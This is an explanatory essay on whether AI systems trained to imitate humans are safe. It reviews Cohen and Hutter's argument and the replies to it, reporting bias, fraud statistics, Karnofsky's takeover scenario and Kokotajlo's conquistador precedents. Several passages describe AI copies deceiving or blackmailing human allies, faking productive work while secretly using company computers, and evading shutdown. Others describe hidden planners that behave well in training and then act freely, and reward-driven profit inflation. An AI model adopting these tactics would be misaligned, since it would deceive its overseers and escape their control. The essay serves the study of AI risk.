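# Are human-typical AI strategies safe, given the harmful tactics recorded in human data?

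## What it means for an AI system's strategy to be typical of humans

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from text that people wrote, so they often behave like people. Some researchers think this resemblance makes them safer, because a system that does what people do should be about as dangerous as people are, and people are fairly predictable. Critics answer that people also defraud and manipulate one another, stage coups and build weapons, and have written down how to do these things. One reply is that societies have long experience of such harms, and can foresee, detect and prevent them more easily than harms nobody has met before. The disagreement arises partly because "typical of humans" can mean several things.

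### How text prediction produces an imitator

Training starts with predicting the next word in a document. The model receives the opening of, say, a news article or a forum thread and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the word the author wrote becomes a little more probable, and repeats this across a vast body of text. Engineers call the resulting model a base model.

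A language model has to make good guesses about people to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story that a base model at their company, Anthropic, completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each character believes and wants. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character, with its typical motives and conduct, that a model has learned from text and can act out. David is one such character, and betraying a colleague in a small way to get a job is a tactic that people use and write about.

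An imitation learner is any system that learns by predicting or reproducing what people do or write in a given situation, and a base model is the simplest example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes a model that copies the humans in its data from one that predicts humans, because the predictor could also produce what some person absent from the data would do. The predictor's output is still limited to what a conceivable human could do. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a perfect copier is more limited because it performs only as well as its source, and imitators that have beaten people have typically done so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably. The tactics of such a system are still human, though its speed may make them more damaging.

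Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The system tries something, a person or an automatic check scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not a person would behave that way. Marks and colleagues point out that programs have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from random settings with no human games to study. Any resemblance between their play and human play comes from the game itself.

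Today's assistants have been through both processes. After the prediction stage, developers put the base model through post-training, in which they reinforce the replies they want and discourage the rest. How much of the imitation survives this is an open question. Marks and colleagues, writing about their own company's product, think that a good deal does. They argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one persona, the helpful assistant, from those the base model already has, because reusing them is easier than building a new kind of agent from nothing. The evidence they cite on whether post-training teaches anything new is mixed. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in their training text, but small models seemed to acquire real skill at hard chess puzzles from scratch. They are unsure how complete their account is, and expect that much heavier post-training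 would leave more room for behaviour that isn't modelled on humans.

An outside study suggests that post-training removes some of a model's likeness to humans. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to people's actual responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. In the Qwen family, however, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Binz and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights, on laboratory tasks such as judging whether a string of letters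 is an English word, so their result is weak evidence about how an assistant would behave when handling a company's accounts. It does mean that "imitation learner" only partly describes a current assistant, though it describes a base model well.

### Common, predictable, harmless

A human-typical strategy is a way of reaching a goal that people have used before. It need not be common, predictable, or harmless. People who argue about imitation often conflate these properties.

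As far as anyone can tell, it is rare for a manager who has missed her profit target to falsify the accounts before the auditors arrive. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 6% of 2,402 cases involved falsified financial statements, the smallest share of any category. But that is a share of investigated frauds, not of managers, and ACFE concedes that deception and concealment may mean the true extent of fraud can never be fully measured.

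Rare or not, what she does would surprise no accountant. ACFE has collected cases for thirty years and finds that fraudsters' methods generally fall into well-established categories; its classification lists just five ways of overstating a company's worth. And the conduct is harmful. The median misstatement in such cases was $1 million, against a median loss of $100,000 where employees stole or misused an organisation's assets. (The two sums are not quite alike, since ACFE counts the whole amount by which the accounts were wrong, and the losses from false accounts fall on many different parties.)

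A tactic can be uncommon, thoroughly understood and damaging, and still be typical of humans in the sense used here. These properties can also combine in other ways. Exaggerating on a job application is common, easy to foresee and does some harm. Spending ten years building a cathedral out of matchsticks is rare, nearly impossible to foresee in any given person, and harmless. Since being common or predictable doesn't make a strategy harmless, showing that it is typical doesn't show that it is safe. Predictability does give observers a chance to prepare, but how much that helps depends on exactly what they can predict.

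### The kind of tactic and the instance

Invoice fraud is a kind of tactic, and a false invoice from a particular supplier on a particular date is an instance of it. An auditor can memorise every scheme in ACFE's classification and still not know whether a given ledger or invoice is false.

The gap between the two is visible in the figures on detection. Among ACFE's cases from the United States and Canada, 74% of the victim organisations had outside auditors examine their financial statements, yet external audits first detected the fraud in 2% of cases. The comparison is unfair to auditors, because most of these frauds were thefts of assets, many probably too small for an audit of the accounts to pick up. But schemes to falsify accounts ran for a median of 24 months before detection, twice the median for all frauds and long enough to outlast at least one annual audit. Worldwide, tips exposed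 43% of frauds, more than any other method, and came most often from employees.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found much the same in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which examined all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended on employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries, rather than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. People with access to information were significantly more likely to speak up. Although all these groups knew the kinds of fraud, the people who exposed one had usually come across that particular case.

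Something similar holds when language models predict people. Binz and colleagues gave their models details about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, but this hardly changed how accurately the models predicted that person's responses. The effect ranged from slightly harmful to slightly helpful and never exceeded 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Earlier studies had found that the same technique can reproduce the responses of a whole population. Knowing what people generally do, then, may not help predict what a particular person will do next.

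A familiar harm comes from a kind of tactic that people have used and recorded before, and a novel harm comes from a kind with no known precedent. Whether a harm counts as familiar therefore depends on how broadly the kind is defined. Almost any scheme an AI system might devise has a precedent if the kind is "deception", but none does if the kind specifies the software and the sums of money involved. The sensible level of detail is the one at which safeguards work. For example, auditors' tests for invented sales are useful however a manager or an AI system came by the idea of inventing them, but they do nothing against a form of misstatement that nobody has written a test for.

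### What the human record contains

People have written a great deal about how to do harm, for many different reasons. Writing on fraud includes indictments and judgments, investigators' reports, textbooks for auditors, and scam scripts that banks and police forces reproduce as warnings. The material on manipulation is more scattered and probably larger, since it includes sales manuals, advice columns and the memoirs of former cult members. Plotters' memoirs, official inquiries and detailed histories describe coups. Writing on weapons includes histories, inspection reports and a technical literature from which governments withhold much of the detail. Novelists and screenwriters have also covered all of these subjects, but their accounts don't have to be accurate.

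The factual part of this record leans heavily towards cases that came to light. If nobody ever questions the manager's accounts, they go into the archive looking like any other accounts, and a model that trains on them learns them as ordinary bookkeeping. The written history of fraud is for the most part a history of concealment that failed. (Coups are an exception, because a successful coup announces itself, while a plot that its authors abandon may leave no trace.)

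A broader distortion comes from what people find worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), found "murdered" about 2.8 million times in roughly a trillion words of web text, compared with about 725,000 times for "breathed" and 610,000 for "hugged". Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles were several hundred times more likely to crash per mile travelled. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the pattern to people leaving out what their readers already take for granted and passing on what will interest them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) states that training text therefore under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones. For example, people rarely write about a manager who closed the books honestly.

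It is less clear how far models inherit the distortion. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the scores that three early models gave to everyday and rare actions with published statistics on how often people do them. The models did better than raw word counts on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating. They did worse on rare and newsworthy events, exaggerating their frequency even more than the text did. One model, trained on web pages, overrated being murdered or arrested. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger models had overcome some biases of this sort, but they tested only the typical colours of objects, which are very different from financial decisions. Both studies are also old for this field.

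The base rate of a tactic is how often it occurs among all recorded human actions, or among the actions people take in one kind of situation. This rate can differ widely between life and text, so even if false accounting is rare among managers, it may not be rare in what a model has read. The prompt can then change how likely the model is to predict the tactic by narrowing its predictions to one situation, which is called conditioning.

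More reassuringly, people who describe a crime usually condemn it and often explain how it failed. ACFE's survey, for example, covers the methods of fraud, but also how perpetrators hid what they did, who noticed, and how often employers dismissed them or courts convicted them. A model that learns to continue such documents learns that false accounts tend to lead to exposure and disgrace. How reassuring this is remains uncertain. Scam scripts and boastful memoirs contain little disapproval, and an investigator who condemns a method still has to describe it. An account of how one fraudster was caught can also show another what mistake to avoid.

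### Three meanings of "safe"

A claim that an imitator is safe may mean that it will not cause human extinction, that it will not cause mass harm (deaths on a large scale or the overthrow of institutions that a whole population depends on), or that it will not commit ordinary crimes such as fraud and theft. These claims differ greatly in strength, and an argument for one may not establish the others. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) call their imitator only "relatively" safe, with respect to whichever unlikely events count as dangerous, and leave the reader to decide which events those are.

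The manager's false accounts threaten nobody's survival and rarely cause mass harm, so an AI system that falsified accounts exactly as she does could pose no threat of extinction and still commit crimes. These categories of harm overlap, however, because ordinary crimes add up. ACFE's members estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, and ACFE applies that figure to the output of the world economy to get a total of more than $5.5 trillion. The method is crude, since revenue and output are different quantities and the 5% is an opinion, but even a small fraction of that sum would be a great deal of harm from individually minor acts.

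Human history is also much better evidence for some of these claims than for others. No person or group has ended the species, but people have killed one another by the million and brought down governments, and they commit fraud every day. If we knew only that a system acted as people have acted, at human speed and in human numbers, we would have some reason to expect it not to cause extinction, much less reason to expect it not to cause mass harm, and strong reason to expect it to commit crimes.

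## The case that an AI system imitating humans is safe

The most developed argument that imitators are safe addresses only extinction. Michael Cohen, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not wipe them out. A full draft was circulating by April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025. The draft opens with a short argument of their own, but most of it answers other people's arguments for the opposite view.

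### An argument from what no human has done

The argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
2. If someone did gain such control, they would be very unlikely to accept human extinction, because very few people would.
3. A system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one.
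4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

So an advanced imitation learner would very probably not take control of humanity and then let it die out. Cohen and Hutter also place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks imitation training would produce a system that kills everybody. Such training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they regard as a safe target where extinction is concerned, so each step of the argument that it would end in extinction needs very careful support.

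The claim about control is a historical fact, and the claim about extinction is a judgement about human character. An imitator would have to depart from human behaviour in both respects to end the species, so a critic must refute both claims. But the conclusion covers only an imitator that both takes control and causes extinction. If the claim about control is false, an imitator might still rule humanity as a tyrant, even if the claim about extinction is true.

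There is some mathematical support for the idea that a good imitator stays close to the people it learns from. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues proved what they describe as the first finite limits on error for an agent in general environments, including ones that never reset, where the agent can't undo a mistake by starting again. But the proof applies to an idealised learner, and developers have no comparable guarantee for a neural network trained on web text.

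Even if a world takeover would be a poor imitation of human behaviour, it does not follow that training would prevent one. Training corrects an imitator in the situations that its data cover. Nobody has ever had a realistic chance to disarm all of humanity, so there is no record of what a person would do with one. An imitator could match people in every other situation and still act differently from them in this one. An observer would easily tell a takeover from human behaviour, but perhaps only once it was under way.

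### Planning as people do, and planning optimally

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that imitators might cause extinction. In most of these, a subroutine inside the imitator has its own goals and takes control of the system's behaviour. Their replies to David Krueger and Gwern Branwen matter most here, because both depend on what the human record does and doesn't contain.

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that, because people plan, a flexible model that learns to reproduce human decisions should learn something close to the planning behind them, but probably won't learn it exactly. For example, a person may look only so far ahead, or want only so much of a thing, and the model may learn the planning without the limit. It would then pursue its goal indefinitely, and might seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Krueger was unsure how much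 weight to give this concern. He allowed that the approximation might be good enough, and that mistakes in imitating a human might be relatively harmless.

Cohen and Hutter explain the worry in terms of simplicity. Learning systems tend to prefer simple explanations of their data, and "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some human actions as optimal. If it were asked to act in a similar situation, it would do what was optimal, and the surest way to achieve X might be to take control of everyone who could interfere.

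Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that a predictor has to account for all of its data. Suppose an imitator learns from the records of thousands of managers trying to meet profit targets. Many cut costs, some chase unpaid bills, and a few falsify the accounts. Someone pursuing the target optimally, in the sense relevant to the argument, would go on to secure control of the auditors, the stock exchange and eventually everybody else. No manager has done this, so a model that predicted it would fit the records badly. The managers' choices may have happened to be optimal in a few situations, but a model that predicted optimal choices in just those situations and human choices everywhere else would be more complicated than one that predicted human choices throughout. They concede that this reply wouldn't work for a dataset made up entirely of optimally planned actions, but doubt that anyone could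 build one, because people generally can't recognise an optimal plan.

They also think the argument mixes up two senses of competence. The first is sensible, high-quality work towards a goal, which seems close enough to human behaviour for an imitator to learn. The second is taking over the world to guarantee the result. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from the second.

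Cohen and Hutter find the same ambiguity in a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He said that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. They answer that humans reason this way fairly well but a bit lazily, and that a system that works out a plan in order to predict a person has not carried it out. If the plan involves sending emails, for example, something would still have to send them.

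This seems convincing as an answer to the literal claim about optimality, but less so against an imitator that overshoots slightly, say by being a little more persistent or less inhibited than the people it learned from. Cohen and Hutter respond to near misses by arguing that training favours whichever explanation fits the data best, so an advanced learner will make the small correction. That should hold where there is enough data to expose the error. But people are rarely sure that a fraud would succeed, and when they are, they rarely write down what they did, so an imitator's mistakes about such moments might never be corrected. Cohen and Hutter only need to rule out extinction, and a modest overshoot of this kind is far from that, but it could still produce more fraud than the managers themselves commit.

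They are also less confident about some of their other replies. One of the six arguments is that an imitator might contain a hidden planner that imitates faithfully during training so that it can act freely afterwards. They reply in part that training would gradually remove such a planner, since it would contribute nothing to accurate prediction. They say this is not a knockdown argument, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

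### Stories about a superintelligence

Branwen, an essayist, published a short story in 2022 in which an AI system takes over the world. He thought the events plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter draw the following argument from it. An imitator of human text comes to treat its recent output as the opening of a story about the origin of a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human. It then writes what it expects to come next in such a story. In the story, the machine seizes control and humanity dies, so the imitator brings about the same outcome.

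Cohen and Hutter doubt that the imitator would make this mistake unprompted. Its training data came from people on Earth, and "a human on Earth is doing this" explains the data better because it is true. They accept that a user could cause the mistake deliberately by giving the model the beginning of such a story. They mention ChaosGPT, a language-model agent that someone instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity.

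Even then, they argue, the imitator would be predicting what a human author writes next, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. An author can make a roughly outlined strategy succeed in a story by deciding how the other characters respond. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in an online document, with the machine's actions carried out through an internet terminal as the author types them. The real world would carry on as before. An imitator of that author would do no better, because it would write the same plan.

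This reply relies entirely on the author's ignorance. Nobody can write a working plan for conquering the planet, but plenty of people, including some novelists, can write one for stealing from an employer. If a former auditor writes about an embezzling bookkeeper, the false invoices in the story might well get past a real accounts department. An AI imitating that author, if connected to the outside world in the same way, would then commit a real theft. So the defence that Cohen and Hutter offer against stories of superintelligence gets weaker as the harm in the story gets closer to something people know how to do.

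The case for safety also depends on whose ignorance the system imitates. Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator that reproduces one author at a time, but a language model learns from specialists in thousands of fields. If it could write as a person who had read all of them, that person's plans might be better than any real author's. Whether they would be good enough for a takeover is speculative, and the improvement would have to be very large.

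### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made another of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter dispute. He has also said that imitation may be safer because an imitator won't deliberately do something that its demonstrator (the person whose behaviour it learns) wouldn't do. A system trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings may find very creative ways of scoring well, and some of them may be harmful.

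If developers reward a system that manages a company for the company's reported profit, it may discover a way to inflate the figure that no accountant has thought of, and training will reinforce that method. A system trained to imitate managers has no such incentive, because its training rewards it for matching what managers do, regardless of the resulting profit.

Christiano's reason supports only the claim that imitation is safer than the alternative, which does not make it safe. He offered it in passing, and added that it would not support the broader claims others in the discussion were making about the dangers of reinforcement learning. Still, it covers more kinds of harm than Cohen and Hutter's argument, because it applies to any harm the demonstrator would avoid. For example, an imitator that learned only from scrupulously honest managers should rarely falsify accounts. But this protection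 depends on who the demonstrators are, and a base model's demonstrators are everyone whose writing is in its training text, including fraudsters. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, has questioned whether even ordinary people are safe in the sense this reasoning requires.

An imitator that stays close to its demonstrator is also unlikely to outperform them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, expected an imitator to act mostly as its mentor would, and proposed a different kind of agent partly for that reason. Their agent also learns with a mentor's help, which it requests less and less often, but they thought it could plausibly do significantly better than some mentors. They offered informal arguments and a toy example in support. Developers who want systems that outperform people have the same motive to go beyond imitation.

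### Whether people lacked the power or the will

Vasco Grilo (2024) shared the draft of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* in April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors work on AI risk. Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it weak. He wrote that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to. He argued that history therefore contains no data on what people would do with the opportunity, and that some would certainly use it to subjugate everyone else.

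If Barnett is right, the first premise is true but gives little reassurance. Harmless behavior by someone who lacks the power to do harm is no evidence that they would stay harmless if they gained it. Barnett's own reason for thinking imitators were probably safe was that imitation is unlikely to make them enormously powerful. He thought this was a poor foundation for long-term safety, since almost any AI design can be made safe by keeping it weak.

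Among other replies, Grilo argued that people get less and less from additional wealth. Someone who received $10 million would have little desire to take serious risks for $10 trillion, which he put at a tenth of the world's resources, and would do better to invest the money in index funds. He argued that a good imitator would share this disposition and stop accumulating power long before it could threaten everyone. Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably share people's diminishing interest in wealth, and so avoid very large risks, but he did not accept that this explains history. He said that many people seek wealth and power, and that he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent if they could get and spend it without penalty.

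Neither of them cited evidence about how people behave with such sums, and there could hardly be any. But the argument from diminishing returns looks weaker for power than for money. Someone who wants a comfortable life can buy index funds instead of making risky investments, but index funds are no such alternative for someone who wants to rule. An AI that imitates people in general would learn from both kinds of people.

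Grilo also pointed out that people generally gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would be behaving unusually for a human. Barnett replied, as before, that people rise gradually because they can't rise faster. He thought it plausible that some would take a sudden leap in power if one were available.

Grilo also replied that there would probably be many imitators, that none would become nearly omnipotent overnight, and that inventions have historically spread through the economy instead of staying with one owner. Any single system that tried to seize control would face all the others, as well as the humans. Barnett agreed, but said this supported his own view, because the argument bases imitators' safety on their lack of overwhelming power, not on their motives. By this point the two disagreed less about the likely outcome than about the reason for it. Grilo had accepted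 that a random person who suddenly gained control of all humanity would pose a significant risk of tyranny, but he thought this situation was very unlikely to arise.

Why imitators would be safe matters because circumstances can change. If they are safe because human motives are benign, they should stay safe as they become more capable. If they are safe because many roughly equal systems hold each other in check, they stay safe only while that balance lasts and the systems don't cooperate against everyone else. The exchange seems to support the second explanation better. Grilo's case for human restraint still offers some reassurance about extinction, since even Barnett was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to cause it.

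Geoffrey Miller disputed that remaining claim. He wrote that an imitator could become an extinction risk if the people it imitates want all or much of humanity to die, and he thought that many people do. He named jihadist terrorists, racists, and radical environmentalists who call for a massive reduction in population. He also argued that human extinction is a logical outgrowth of some philosophies that prioritize ending suffering.

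Grilo answered that such groups won't train the most powerful models. He estimated that Google's Gemini cost $630 million and expected leading models to keep getting more expensive, so by the time a terrorist group could afford a model like Gemini, the leading models would be far ahead. The leading models would imitate the majority of people, who don't favour extinction. He added that calling for fewer people is very different from being willing to kill them, and that the danger depends on the share of the world's resources that violent groups control, which he expected to shrink.

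The distinction between calling for deaths and causing them is fair, especially for a record made of text, which contains much more talk than action. The point about who trains the models is less persuasive. A language model predicts what the author of a given document would write next, rather than averaging all its authors into one moderate person. If the document is an extremist's manifesto, the most likely continuation is more of the manifesto. A model can therefore imitate Miller's extremists as long as something they wrote ended up in its training data, even if they had no part in training it.

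Grilo also observed that killing the six billion people who aren't Muslim would be terrible but still quite far from extinction, since the world's population was only two billion in 1927. This is a valid defence of Cohen and Hutter's thesis, but it also shows how much harm could occur even if the thesis is true.

### What follows if the argument succeeds

If Cohen and Hutter are right on every point, imitators are very unlikely to cause an outcome that no human has caused and hardly any human would accept. The clearest example is extinction after a total takeover, and ruling that out would be a considerable achievement.

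The same reasoning doesn't rule out outcomes with a human precedent. The first premise becomes false if "total control over humanity" is replaced with "control over one country", because people have seized countries many times. Some of them then killed their subjects in very large numbers, so a version of the second premise about mass killing would also be doubtful. The argument doesn't apply to fraud either, because some managers falsify accounts, and a system that accurately imitated managers in general would sometimes do the same.

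Fraud and coups are counterexamples to the claim that a system is safe in general because it behaves like a person, but not to Cohen and Hutter's paper, which makes a narrower claim.

Large numbers of imitators are an intermediate case. Cohen and Hutter ask whether an imitator would do something that no human has done, which is a suitable question for a single system acting as one person. But ten thousand copies of one model, each behaving as an ambitious official might, could together produce an unprecedented result even if each individual act had a precedent. Grilo's competing systems might prevent this, but the premises about individual humans don't rule it out.

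Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term, including those trained with reinforcement learning. Developers train such agents to be as competent as possible, whether or not they resemble people. In a 2022 paper with Michael Osborne, Cohen and Hutter identified plausible conditions under which running a sufficiently competent long-term planner would probably lead to human extinction. They advise regulators to restrict the spread of these planners and to treat imitators differently, so that heavy rules on safer algorithms don't delay the most important rules.

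This distinction would put today's leading language models on the less protected side. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, class them all as reinforcement learning agents, trained with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. They argue that this penalty may fail to control an advanced agent. The case for imitation applies most directly to the base models.

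## The case that ordinary human tactics are enough to cause great harm

The opposing argument starts from the same resemblance between imitators and people, and has three premises:

1. The human record contains tactics that have caused great harm, including coups, conquests and large frauds.
2. An imitation learner trained on that record learns those tactics along with everything else.
3. Being able to predict a kind of conduct does not make its effects small.

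Therefore, showing that a system resembles humans does not show that it is safe.

Nobody in the debate disputes the history. Christiano's reasoning gives some grounds to doubt that an imitator of scrupulous people would learn the harmful tactics, but it doesn't extend to base models. The premise about prediction is hard to deny as worded. People who find familiar harms reassuring can accept it and add that societies can usually limit the harms they foresee. Cohen and Hutter could accept the whole argument, since they claim only that imitators are unlikely to cause extinction.

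This argument removes one reason for thinking imitators are safe, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous. People who follow a fraud trial learn how the fraud worked, and very few of them go on to commit fraud. To show that imitators are dangerous, a critic also has to argue that they would sometimes use the harmful tactics they have learned, and that the results would be severe when they did.

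### Whether people are safe to imitate

Wei Dai has argued since 2018 that AI designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe. The approach he warns against starts from that assumption and tries to prove, step by step, that increasingly powerful systems stay safe when a team of humans trains them and works alongside them. Dai expects many AI safety problems to have counterparts in people, in which case the proof fails at its first step. He also thinks designers might be able to build AI systems that are safer than people from the start. He has asked for empirical evidence of how big the problem is, so his claim is better read as a warning about an assumption than as a finding about human nature.

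Dai raised the same worry about imitators in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 online discussion. Michael Cohen opened the discussion by asking whether many fast human imitations could police the world well enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He proposed recording groups of people in a house with a computer, and choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Dai thought the idea worth investigating, but he shared another participant's concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

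One commenter in the discussion wrote that people are reasonably benign while they have little power compared with others, but that in unusual cases their aims quickly diverge from other people's, and that the same is true of groups that gain power. The commenter expected a group of human imitators to become a clique hostile to actual humans.

An imitator's circumstances would be unusual from the start. Another participant pointed out that its plans would have to involve copying itself and thinking faster as it gained computing power, and nobody in the training data has ever done either. Dai also doubts that ordinary revulsion would restrain it the way it restrains most people whose political theories seem to call for a massacre. He thinks gut instincts formed in a narrow range of situations, and that people can't trust them outside it.

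Cohen replied that he didn't think everyone would end up dead if developers trained imitators on well-adjusted people, however strange the imitators' situation became. He also thought the operators could stay in control, because they could easily reward and punish imitators, decide what information reached them and watch everything they did, which he called "a dictator's dream". Judging from history, he thought keeping power over a vast number of people was a solvable problem. Dai answered that he had not seen a very robust solution, and that such power might corrupt the real people who held it.

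The two disagreed more about what imitators would do than about what they could do. Cohen's plan requires that human-level imitators could overpower everybody else. He was "pretty sure" that seven billion of them would be enough, and thought he might come to believe that a thousand would. He had in mind tasks such as hacking and phishing (tricking people into giving away access to their computers). He evidently thought that enough imitators using ordinary human tactics could control the world, but he doubted that they would turn those tactics on their operators.

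### Human skill in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and assumes that it costs far more to create than to run.

The arithmetic uses estimates that Karnofsky adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Suppose training the system takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run roughly 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and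 rent more computers, so their number would grow. These inputs are guesses about a system that Karnofsky placed around 2036. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the total, but even 30 million skilled workers would be a very large organisation.

Karnofsky then asks what such a population could do if it coordinated against humanity. Its most obvious weakness is that people can switch off its servers, so it would need computers that nobody was likely to switch off. He lists ways to get them, most of which humans have long used. The copies could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later, and have those allies rent property and servers for them. They could also fake evidence of productive work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the verge of revolt, which mostly avoids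 isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning.

Nearly every step in this scenario has a human precedent. Two exceptions are research into advanced weapons, which might produce something new, and the number of participants, since no human conspiracy has had hundreds of millions of skilled members. The argument therefore depends on the scale at which familiar tactics are used. Societies can withstand these tactics when a few thousand people use them, but might be overwhelmed if a few hundred million did.

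Karnofsky sets motive aside and asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that try to overthrow them together. The other side denies that imitation learners would do this. Grilo expected rival imitators to hold each other in check, and Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks the objection fails if the systems' goals differ from people's and the systems are willing to cooperate with each other.

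Imitators might not cooperate so well. Human conspirators quarrel, lose their nerve and inform on each other, and a faithful imitation of a human conspiracy would include informers too. But copies of a single model might agree with one another far more than any group of people does. Which tendency would prevail is an empirical question that history can't answer, because no human conspiracy has consisted of copies.

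### Small forces that overthrew empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a takeover might not need large numbers. He describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When the capital rebelled, the Spaniards killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses, but they returned and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, told the emperor that he came in peace, and seized him at their meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had carried out a plan to capture strategic ports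 around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes fighting opponents who had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquerors' success. He guesses, as a self-described non-expert, that they were also better at strategy and diplomacy, including knowing how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. These skills were not new in human history, and he concludes that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people suppose.

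Most of the people who fought for Cortés were local allies, which complicates the claim that a small force conquered the Aztec empire. At the final assault on the capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so around 99% of his army was local. Kokotajlo argues that the alliances support his case, because the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and ruled them as well. He suggests that an AI might similarly come to power as the adviser to one human faction in a war against another. The need for allies still limits the lesson, because Cortés relied on a large population that already resented its rulers, and a small force without one might have achieved very little.

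Other critics think disease mostly explains the conquests. Smallpox had killed an Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro's invasion, and the struggle over the succession became a civil war. An empire that has lost its leaders and much of its population may barely function, so defeating it is little evidence of the victor's cunning. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it struck Cortés's native allies too, and that he still had to fight a gigantic army to take the city. Kokotajlo also points out that disease played no part in Afonso's success (though Afonso was capturing ports, which is easier than conquering an empire). In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

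Kokotajlo's reply seems stronger for Mexico than for Peru, where disease and civil war had already done so much damage. We also can't tell from three successful conquests how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo responds that the three came from the same small region and period, and that there weren't many failures alongside them. He wrote the essay after predicting, from the first two cases, that he would find a third.

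He attributes the conquerors' cunning to experience. Pizarro had probably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had no such experience, so the tactics were new to them. These conquests are therefore poor evidence about harms that both sides know well. Coups are a better test, because every government knows what a coup is.

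### Seizing a single country

Instructions for staging a coup are public. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* came out in New York in 1969, and Gregor Ferguson's *Coup d'État: A Practical Manual* followed in 1987. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) draws on both, among 14 earlier sources, for its dataset of coups. Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, before either book came out, so the books can't have caused the peak. Most readers of such a book aren't in a position to use it. Luttwak defined a coup as the work of a segment of the state apparatus, and someone with no hold over soldiers or officials can't stage one by following instructions.

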